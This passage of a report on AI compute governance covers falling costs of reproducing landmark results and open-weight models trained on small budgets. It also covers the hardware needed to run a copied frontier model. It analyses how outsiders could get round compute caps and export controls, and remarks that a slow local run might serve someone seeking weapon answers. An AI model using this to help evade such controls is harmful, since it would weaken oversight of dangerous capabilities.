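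Many of the 36 innovations needed very little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4e19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of an H100's. One H100 could now repeat them in little more than a day. Nine of the innovations used a negligible number of operations, often because they produce the same mathematical result more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run. Some of these nine still require a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a method of dividing training among many chips, used the equivalent of 50 H100s.

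Barnett then estimated that either limiting total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2 or limiting hardware to eight H100s would have excluded only about half of the innovations. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

Caps on compute may work better in future. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the total compute used grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the speed of the hardware grew by a factor of 2.1. If both trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1e24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. But these figures measure what researchers used, and people with more hardware tend to run bigger experiments, so they would use less under a cap. However, the papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at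 scale, so finding the innovations took more compute than Barnett's totals.

Counting innovations also treats them as equally important. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch to the transformer alone accounts for 72% of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude. A cap that excluded half of all innovations could therefore prevent almost all of the progress or almost none.

Josephson (2025), who co-wrote Sanderson's study, is more optimistic about controls. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, he argues that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate, so hardware limits would slow such discoveries. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that leading companies' "small" experiments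 now use dozens or hundreds of H100s.

The transformer is evidence for Davidson's view, because its advantage was visible early. By Sanderson and colleagues' figures, it matched the best earlier translation system with about a twentieth of the compute, in a run of only 3.3e18 FLOP. Josephson's argument is stronger when it comes to testing ideas. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. Even if a compute cap did not stop people from having new ideas, it would make it harder to tell which ones work at scale.

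In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett argues that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some of the research itself. They could track researchers and interview them about their work, which is easier while only a few people can advance the frontier. He rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

Restrictions on human researchers would slow algorithmic progress much less once AI systems could do the research. Improving training data may be especially easy to automate, because a system can filter text in different ways, train small models on the results and keep the filters that work. Ho expects a shortage of compute to limit the acceleration, but gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. That would lower R from 1e27 FLOP to 1e22 FLOP, which ten gaming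 cards could perform in about a year.

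## The falling cost of repeating landmark AI results

The histories of a few famous results show how soon a small group could repeat each one. Yearly rates don't show this because they average over many models. Each history depends on what counts as the same result, which is usually a score on one kind of test.

### Image recognition

AlexNet set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. For Hernandez and Brown, a later network matches it if the correct label is among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test photographs. Their figures imply that AlexNet took about 2.7e17 FLOP to reach this level and that EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, took 6e15. The newer network performed about half as many operations per photograph (0.39 billion against 0.77 billion) and went through the training collection 4 times instead of 90:

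(90 / 4) × (0.77 / 0.39) ≈ 44

The saving depends partly on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and counting only those would reduce the saving to 30-fold. The 6e15 FLOP also exclude the compute used to find EfficientNet's design, which came partly from an automated search through many possible networks.

The dollar cost of repeating a result can fall faster than the FLOP required. In DAWNBench, a public contest, entrants cut the cost of training a network to 92.9% accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP needed to reach that accuracy fell only tenfold over four years, so cheaper cloud computing and better use of chips probably explain most of the drop in cost.

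A small laboratory could afford to train AlexNet even when it was new. Three researchers at the University of Toronto trained it on two gaming graphics cards in under a week. One H100 at 40% utilisation could perform the same number of operations in 11 minutes.

### Go

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. About a year later, its successor, AlphaZero, matched it with roughly an eighth of the compute, by Hernandez and Brown's estimate. DeepMind still used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips for several days. Facebook trained its replica, ELF OpenGo, on 2,000 V100 GPUs for about two weeks. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that ELF won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

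*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which surpassed ELF after 19 days of training on about 27 V100s. That equals 1.4 V100-years, about one-fiftieth of the 74 V100-years used for ELF. Assuming 40% utilisation, training compute fell from about 9e22 FLOP to 2e21. Eight H100s could now do as much computation as KataGo's training in less than a week, for about $3,700 at $3 per chip per hour.

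Much of the saving came from getting more information out of each game. A self-taught Go program has to learn both which moves are good and who is winning. Long searches help with the moves, but each game gives only one final result to learn from. KataGo searches at length on a quarter of its turns and briefly on the rest, so it finishes more games with the same compute. It also learns to predict who will own each point on the board, which shows the network which area it misjudged. Wu removed six groups of improvements one at a time and measured how much longer training then took:

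1.37 × 1.25 × 1.60 × 1.30 × 1.65 × 1.55 ≈ 9.1

He suspects that 9.1 is too low, because several improvements became more useful as training went on. Differences in software and hardware probably explain some of the remaining gap. The last two factors rely on features of Go, and the other factors multiply to 3.6. Even the general techniques may need adjusting for other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that a division of compute that suits Go may not suit chess.

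Wu tested KataGo in matches against ELF. KataGo won 239 of 400 games when both searched equally far, and 254 of 400 when both had 7.5 seconds per move. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so nobody could test KataGo against it, and the 50-fold reduction in compute applies only to the comparison with ELF. Match results can also hide weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* shows that opponents trained to exploit KataGo can beat it.

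### Protein structure

Compute was a smaller obstacle to repeating AlphaFold 2, the much stronger successor to AlphaFold. DeepMind trained it in about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, which would cost about $34,000 at Google's 2019 price of $8 an hour for eight cores. Assuming 40% utilisation, the training took about 2.6e21 FLOP, slightly more than KataGo's.

In 2021 DeepMind released the trained AlphaFold 2 model and the code to run it, but not the code to train it. Academics led by a group at Columbia University rebuilt the training process and in 2022 released OpenFold, which was about as accurate on newly determined protein structures. Rebuilding the missing code and preparing the data delayed them more than any shortage of chips.

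### GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, has the best-documented history. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has reproduced it in two public projects, llm.c and nanochat:

| Date | Project | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original | 32 TPU v3 devices | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $672 |
| 2025 | nanochat at its launch | 8 H100s | 12 hours | $288 |
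| January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| Early March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s | 2.02 hours | $48 |
| Mid-March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s | 1.65 hours | $40 |

The 2019 and January 2026 figures are Karpathy's, quoted in Willison (2026). The 2024 run comes from Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, and the launch version comes from Willison's *nanochat*. The early March run is listed on the project's own page, also titled *nanochat*. The last training time in the table comes from RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, and its cost assumes the same rate of $24 an hour for eight H100s.

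The standard for matching GPT-2 has changed. In 2024 Karpathy compared accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. The 2026 runs had to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, an average over 22 tests.

### Why GPT-2 became nearly 600 times cheaper

The cost of a training run depends on three things:

cost = FLOP / (utilisation × peak FLOP per dollar)

Chip prices are the easiest to compare. In 2019, a TPU v3 device cost $8 an hour and ran at up to 4.2e14 FLOP/s, or 1.9e17 FLOP per dollar at full speed. An H100 at $3 an hour provides 1.2e18 FLOP per dollar, 6.3 times as many.

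Utilisation is harder to establish because it depends on how much text OpenAI used. Karpathy estimates 100 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on that much text would have taken 9e20 FLOP. The 32 devices could have performed 8.1e21 FLOP in 168 hours, so OpenAI used about 11% of their capacity. The January 2026 run took 4.33e19 FLOP, according to Mintlify, which hosts documentation for nanochat. That was 49% of what eight H100s could have done in the time, or 4.5 times OpenAI's utilisation.

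The remaining saving is the fall in FLOP, from 9e20 to 4.33e19. It comes from better algorithms and data, and amounts to about 21-fold. The same calculation for the 2024 run, with about 30 billion tokens, divides the history in two:

| Cause | 2019–2024 | 2024–January 2026 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 5.4 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Better use of chips | 3.5 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Better algorithms and data | 3.3 | 6.2 | 21 |
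| Total fall in cost | 64 | 9.2 | 589 |

Until 2024, most of the fall in cost came from chips getting cheaper and being used more efficiently, and since then most of it has come from needing fewer operations. The comparison is rough because the test changed between the two periods.

The split between better use and better algorithms is uncertain. *Measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, by one of the researchers behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, analyses the same history and suggests that the number of times OpenAI went through its text could be three times higher or lower than the ten passes Karpathy assumes. This would change the split but not the total gain, which is the product of the two factors. With three times as many passes, better algorithms and data would account for 62-fold and better use for 1.5-fold. With a third as many, the figures would be 7-fold and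 13-fold.

That analysis attributes a factor of ten of the fall in cost up to 2024 to chips, mainly because it assumes an H100's peak speed is twice the 16-bit figure used here. It also questions how much of the data saving came from better text. OpenAI trained on a small collection many times, while the later runs trained once on a large one, so OpenAI might have saved a lot of compute by collecting more text of the same quality. But the choice of text clearly matters, because switching to a different collection in March 2026 cut nanochat's training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

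Better algorithms and data change the margin by lowering R, while cheaper and better-used chips change it by raising U for anyone with a fixed budget. For GPT-2, R fell 21-fold and the computation a dollar bought rose 28-fold, so each contributed about half of the 2.8-order-of-magnitude fall in cost. Controls can make chips more expensive for outsiders, but they cannot take back a published method. There is also little room left to use chips better, since a run that already uses 49% of its chips' capacity can at most double that share.

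### The NanoGPT speed-run

Volunteers have cut the cost of training a smaller version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, much further. In the NanoGPT speed-run, they compete to train such a model on eight H100s until its loss on a fixed collection of text falls to 3.28. In 2024, the competition started from a time of 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. In June 2026 it reached 77.34 seconds, as Wang (2026) reported in a social-media post. That run is 35 times faster than the starting time and, at $24 an hour, costs about 50 cents.

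The chips and the text stayed the same throughout, so better hardware and data cannot explain the gain. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that nearly all of it came from using fewer operations, and that everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records set up to March 2026 by where the main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented for the speed-run made it 1.6 times faster. Most of the progress therefore came from applying published work. One invention was Muon, a method of adjusting parameters during training that Moonshot later used for Kimi K2. A small experiment can thus produce a method that works in very large runs, although the founder of the speed-run expects some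 of its tricks to fail at larger scales.

The price of a record run leaves out the experiments that led to it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reported that two AI coding agents had reduced the number of training steps on a related track from 2,990 to 2,930. They used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours on H200s, which are more powerful than H100s. Even at the H100's price of $3 an hour, cutting the steps by 2% would have cost $42,000, about as much as training GPT-2 did in 2019. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports that the Yale students who held the main record that month went through dozens of failed experiments to save 0.6 seconds.

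### How far the pattern generalises

Like other developers catching up, Wu and Karpathy started from known methods, Wu from AlphaZero's training process and Karpathy from GPT-2's architecture. Neither had to pay to test the earlier ideas that failed. The cost of a reproduction is therefore weak evidence of what a small group would need to achieve something for the first time. It is better evidence of how long a group would need to catch up, provided the first developer publishes as much as DeepMind and OpenAI did.

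A model can also match GPT-2 on one test and still be worse at something the test doesn't measure. The llm.c run, for instance, used text chosen for its educational value, which may resemble HellaSwag more closely than GPT-2's training text did. CORE is a safer standard because it combines 22 tests, though scores still vary somewhat from run to run.

These cases are also famous partly because their costs fell so far. In 2013, Katja Grace studied progress in six areas of computing and considered her estimates optimistic for a similar reason. According to Hernandez and Brown, she thought people notice problems where progress is fast, and that problems with good measures probably improve faster.

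But reproduction histories can also understate progress, because they begin only when someone first succeeds. Hernandez and Brown suggest that matching the original AlphaGo by scaling up an earlier game-playing method could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Nobody tried this, so reproduction histories leave out the saving.

### How long the results stayed out of reach

If a small laboratory can afford a few dozen chips for some weeks, it could have afforded to repeat AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 from the start, and superhuman Go about two years after it was first achieved. GPT-2 was a borderline case. Two recent graduates trained a replica within months of its announcement in 2019, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The cost took another five years to fall below $1,000.

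Individuals can now come close to repeating GPT-2 on their own hardware. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* (Thomas, 2025) describes training a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, and almost as good, in 48 hours on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. An RTX 4090's specialised matrix circuits can reach about 1.65e14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, the card would need about eight days for the full-size nanochat run of January 2026.

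None of these results originally took much more compute than outsiders can use today. Even ELF's 9e22 FLOP is less than a tenth of the 1e24 FLOP used as an example of U, so an outsider with 1e24 FLOP could repeat the original run without any of the later improvements. If a system first took 1e27 FLOP, repeating the original run would take 1,000 times as much compute as that outsider has.

GPT-2's history may also be a poor guide to how fast the compute needed for such a system would fall. A 21-fold reduction over seven years is about 1.5-fold a year, slower than any of the main estimates for language models in general. At that rate, the compute needed to match GPT-4's abilities would fall from 2.1e25 FLOP in 2023 to 1e24 in 2030. At a factor of 3 a year, it would have reached 1e24 by the end of 2025.

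## Strong language models trained on small budgets

The compute needed to match GPT-4 fell faster than GPT-2's history would suggest. In December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4, DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model trained with less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did about as well as GPT-4o, a later and stronger OpenAI model. DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.6 million, which seemed to show that a frontier model could now be trained cheaply.

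Training compute fell about 2.9-fold a year, or somewhat more if we account for V3 being better than GPT-4. This is close to the threefold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for pre-training, so V3 departed less from the earlier trend than its price suggested.

### DeepSeek-V3 compared with Llama

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion on each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took

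6 × 3.7e10 × 1.48e13 ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8e25 FLOP to train, nearly 12 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Almost all of the difference arises because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. Josephson finds a similar ratio in chip time, with 2.788 million hours on H800s for V3 and 30.84 million hours on H100s for Llama. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips.

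Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calls it implausible that DeepSeek understated its costs, as some people suspected, because the reported chip time is, if anything, long for 3.3e24 FLOP. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly using 8-bit numbers and got only about 23% of the speed its chips can reach in that format. Much of the loss came from communication between chips. For each token, V3 uses only a few of its "experts", which are parts of the network spread across many chips. Sending every token to its eight experts over the slower network links would have taken 11 days, and training requires several transfers of this size. To reduce the delay, DeepSeek sent data while the chips were calculating and routed most transfers over faster links.

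### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek's figure is the 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. According to the technical report, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and overheads. The final run never had to return to an earlier saved version, but the total would not include any failed runs before it.

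Buying chips takes far more money upfront than renting them for one run. At an assumed $25,000 each, the 2,048 H800s would cost about $51 million before networking and buildings. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from examples generated by another DeepSeek model, and the 5,000 chip-hours listed for post-training are far too few to include training that model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

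Experiments are probably the largest omission. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho finds that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) spent much more on compute for experiments than for final training runs. Both companies needed the experiments even though they have far smaller budgets than the leading American companies and can read published research.

For chip controls, these omissions matter less when a developer is copying an existing model than when it is building something new. A developer repeating V3 can use DeepSeek's detailed report to skip many of the experiments, but still needs the 3.3e24 FLOP. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation could do that much computation in about three months. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that 1e24 FLOP, the example of what outsiders can manage,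 would cost only around a million dollars.

### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model called R1. DeepSeek published scores on 11 benchmarks for both R1 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and o1 scored higher on six. R1 cost users $2.20 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60. Epoch AI attributes most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin, so the prices are a poor guide to how much compute the two models needed.

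DeepSeek trained R1 mainly through reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each question, a program or another model grades them, and the algorithm strengthens the answers that scored above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, they all have the same score and the model learns nothing from that question. In earlier work, DeepSeek used 64 answers per question. A model with a 1% chance of answering correctly would then succeed at least once with probability

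1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 0.47

If a model had a 0.01% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would have only a 0.6% chance of solving it at least once in 60 attempts, and nearly all the computation would be wasted. This is why reinforcement learning works much better on a strong base model, and why Epoch AI thinks having a model like V3 was most of the difficulty in making R1.

The chip time for R1 follows from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek used 512 H800s for 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a first version, and for about 80 more hours to train R1 itself. Another 5,000 chip-hours went into making example answers:

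512 × (198 + 80) + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 chip-hours

At $2 an hour this is $294,000, the widely reported cost of R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that this excludes about $6 million for the base model, V3. The figure also excludes preliminary experiments on a smaller model. R1's training used about 5% as much chip time as V3's.

Before DeepSeek published these hours, Epoch AI had estimated that R1-Zero took 6.1e23 FLOP. That estimate must be too high, because 512 H800s at full 8-bit speed can perform only about 5.5e23 FLOP in 198 hours. At V3's utilisation they would have performed about 1.3e23 FLOP. R1 and V3 together therefore took roughly 3.5e24 FLOP, slightly less than the 4e24 that Epoch AI lists.

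### Reasoning models for less than $500

Within weeks of R1, academic groups presented reasoning models that cost even less. Three of the best known all started from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and the scores are the developers' own:

| | s1 | Sky-T1 | TinyZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | A group led from Stanford | UC Berkeley | UC Berkeley |
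| Base model | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
| Training material | 1,000 questions with reasoning by Google's Gemini | 17,000 examples with reasoning by Alibaba's QwQ | Its own attempts at number puzzles |
| Training cost | About $20 (16 H100s for 26 minutes) | About $450 (8 H100s for 19 hours) | Less than $30 |
| AIME 2024, base model | 27% | 17% | Not tested |
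| AIME 2024, after training | 57% | 43% | Not tested |

The scores are imprecise because this AIME set has only 30 questions. The two groups reported different results for the same base model. Part of s1's gain came from forcing the model to produce longer reasoning during the test, and it scored 50% without this.

The low costs cover only the last step of training. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the 32-billion-parameter model took about 3.5e24 FLOP, slightly more than V3. Fine-tuning that model to produce s1 took about 1e19 FLOP at 40% utilisation, or 1/350,000 as much. Nearly all of s1's mathematical knowledge was already in the Qwen model's parameters before the Stanford group began.

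The second saving came from the training examples. A thousand worked solutions can teach a model to work at length and check its steps, though not much mathematics. The solutions for s1 came from a Google model that already did this well, and the cost of s1 doesn't include training that model. Sky-T1 used solutions from QwQ in the same way. Competition mathematics also suits such training because the answers are short and easy to check.

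TinyZero was trained by reinforcement learning, without a teacher model, to combine given numbers into a target number. During training, it began to try out possibilities and check them. This is better evidence than s1 that reasoning methods can emerge without copying a stronger model. But the result covers only one kind of puzzle, and when the Berkeley group tried the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, it only guessed.

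Some later projects build on even more earlier work. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model whose training cost about $4,500 and took 3,800 hours on A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chip before the H100. Its developers applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers, so the $4,500 excludes the cost of training Qwen, V3 and R1. The paper's main thesis is that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things a model can already do, which would explain why it costs so little once someone has built the base model.

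### How much distillation saves

Strictly, distillation means training a student model to match the probabilities that its teacher gives to every possible next token. A developer who copies a rival's closed model can usually train only on the text that model writes. *DeepSeek-V4* describes strict distillation within one company. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single student to match all the specialists' probabilities on answers the student had written.

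DeepSeek also trained several Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. Ho compares the results, where GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four choices each:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 80% | 97% | 72% |
| Student | 32 billion | 73% | 94% | 62% |
| Student | 14 billion | 70% | 94% | 59% |
| Student | 7 billion | 56% | 93% | 49% |
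| Student | 1.5 billion | 29% | 84% | 34% |

Ho estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. For the largest student model, this requires about 8e20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train that student. The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH but is not far above guessing on GPQA. A developer can therefore save a great deal of compute on a narrow skill, but much less on broad knowledge.

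Ho thinks distillation reduces the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and calls the evidence shoddy. Part of that evidence is Olmo 3, a model that outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training also used other methods, so distillation contributed at most a factor of six. The other evidence is that people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, although GPT-5 mini does much worse on some tests.

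Companies also disagree over who may use the method. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude. A frontier company can respond by refusing access or hiding its models' reasoning. A developer who wants a model to carry out long tasks with software tools will probably still need large-scale reinforcement learning, because the model has to learn from its own mistakes.

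### The compute of newer open-weight models

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and publishes compute estimates for some of the models on it. The table pairs three open-weight models with closed models that had similar scores:

| Open-weight model | FLOP | Score | Closed model | FLOP | Score | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 4.0e24 | 142 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3.3e25 | 142 | 8 |
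| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 4.2e24 | 146 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 147 | 119 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8e24 | 148 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6e25 | 150 | 11 |

Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and most of the scores are uncertain by several points. The comparison with Grok 4 also exaggerates V3.2's efficiency, since Ho thinks xAI used its compute inefficiently. The other two ratios are more informative and suggest that an open-weight developer could come close to a leading closed model within about half a year, using roughly a tenth of the compute.

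The largest open-weight training runs have since grown. DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7e24 FLOP, and Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026, took 1e25 to 2e25. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so Moonshot has taken V3's main way of saving compute further. Pre-training for GLM-5.3 took less, about 7e24 FLOP. The training compute for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, another leading open-weight model, is unknown.

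Open-weight developers increased their compute three- to sixfold in the 19 months from V3 to K3. They have stayed close to the frontier through both better methods and bigger training runs. But a given level of ability can be reached with less compute. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the base version of V4-Flash beat the base version of V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's internal tests, although pre-training V4-Flash took only 2.5e24 FLOP.

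These models may have used more training compute than their level of ability required. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds that developers now use about 20 times more data per active parameter than was compute-optimal in the Chinchilla experiments. They do this because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. Someone who cared only about training compute could train a larger model on less text and probably reach the same ability with fewer operations.

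### How far open-weight models are behind

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its combined index. In October 2025, it put the lag at three months. The current gap is eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports a similar result using the Artificial Analysis index. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but GLM-5.2 scored 51 while the best closed model scored 60.

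Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models* measures how long after a closed model the first open model reached the same score on 17 benchmarks. For example, R1 reached several scores 4.3 months after o1-preview. The recent lag is four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 and have grown since.

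The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily for well-known tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. But the private tests may overstate the gap. To keep the questions secret, testers often use outside companies to host open models, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to some of the private mathematics problems, which could have raised the scores of closed models. The true gap probably lies between the two sets of results, although the analysis suggests that the gap on real work may be larger than on any benchmark.

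Some evidence suggests that these models lag further behind the leading models in particular skills than Epoch AI's overall index shows. In November 2025, METR found that Kimi K2 could complete 58-minute tasks half the time, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet from nine months earlier. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking, the version released that November, scores several points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the index. The lag in hacking is six to seven months, also longer than the lag on the index.

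Commercial use is a rougher test, but it shows that benchmark scores can overstate a model's usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite its scores, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other long tasks that produce most of Anthropic's revenue. Axios also reports a surge in companies' use of open models, mainly because the leading closed ones are too expensive (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). If these accounts are right, open models have closed part of the gap in real work since early 2025, even though their measured lag on benchmarks has grown.

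### Whether the requirement is low only for followers

This evidence could mean that R for near-frontier ability is low, or that it is low only after a richer company has paid to develop frontier models. The chip-hours behind V3 support the first conclusion. They cover all of pre-training, starting from random parameters, and the arithmetic is consistent. DeepSeek also did not depend on a secret lead in method. Epoch AI guessed in January 2025 that DeepSeek was about six months behind American companies in efficiency. If so, those companies could have trained a model like V3 with even less compute. R1-Zero also supports the first conclusion, because it learned to reason by trial and error, without worked examples from o1.

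The cheap academic models are evidence for the second conclusion. Their budgets covered only adding a skill to an existing model, Qwen2.5, and they could not have been built without it. The steady lag also fits this conclusion. If clever methods alone were enough, a company with a small budget would probably have taken the overall lead at some point, and none has. But the lag would also persist if everyone had equally good methods and the leaders used more compute, so it does not show that followers owe their results to copying.

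Companies behind the leaders benefit from knowing what works, and several produced reasoning models within months of o1's release. Ho doubts that this kind of copying could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, partly because the leaders also copy the followers.

Distillation could help followers more, because it makes the final run smaller. As a rough calculation, suppose that using stronger models cut the compute needed to train Kimi K2.5 fivefold, a guess in line with Ho's "several-fold". Without them, it would have needed 2.9e25 FLOP instead of 5.8e24, which is still less than half of the estimate for GPT-5. An outsider limited to 1e24 FLOP would then fall short by about 1.5 orders of magnitude instead of 0.8. Losing access to stronger models would therefore delay that outsider by about a year and a half if R falls threefold a year, or about eight months if it falls tenfold a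 year.

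## Running and modifying a model that already exists

The compute requirement, R, applies only to whoever trains a system first. An outsider who can get a copy of the model doesn't have to catch up, because running it takes far less hardware. Barnett says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics chips to train but only a few to run. He puts the largest open-weight models at around 1 terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

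### The memory a large model needs

To answer at a useful speed, chips have to keep the model's parameters in their own fast memory, so memory usually decides how many chips a model needs:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model when its parameters came out in July 2026, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5,600 gigabytes at the common precision of 16 bits, or two bytes, each. But Moonshot adapted the model during post-training to work with 4-bit parameters, as its model card on Hugging Face explains. At half a byte each, they take up

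2.8e12 × 0.5 = 1.4e12 bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

The real files are a little larger, partly because some of the network keeps 16-bit precision. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, measured them at 1,561 gigabytes.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them could barely hold the files. Running the model takes extra memory for the text it is working on, and operators usually divide a model among whole servers of eight chips. Hyperstack ran K3 on four such servers, or 32 chips. The easiest way to run it is on eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

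| Hardware | Total memory (gigabytes) | Holds Kimi K3 (1,561 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 | No |
| 8 H100s | 640 | No |
| 8 B300s | 2,304 | Yes |
| 32 H100s | 2,560 | Yes |

Pre-training K3 took an estimated 1e25 to 2e25 FLOP, which would occupy 3,200 to 6,400 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Running it takes 100 to 200 times fewer chips. The gap is narrower than Barnett's because K3 is unusually large and its training run was smaller than frontier runs.

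The hardware is modest in absolute terms. Hyperstack's 32 H100s cost $64 an hour to rent and draw about 41 kilowatts before cooling, as much as roughly 40 homes. Yotta Labs (2026), another company that rents out chips, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for production. Someone running the model only for themselves can manage with fewer.

A computer without enough memory to hold a model can still run it, but slowly. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, which take up about 58 gigabytes. A gaming computer that read them from a fast solid-state drive at 10 gigabytes per second would produce a token about every six seconds and a 10,000-token answer in 16 hours. That is too slow for a long cyberattack, but it might be enough for someone who wants a few answers about a weapon.

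### What fits on a gaming card

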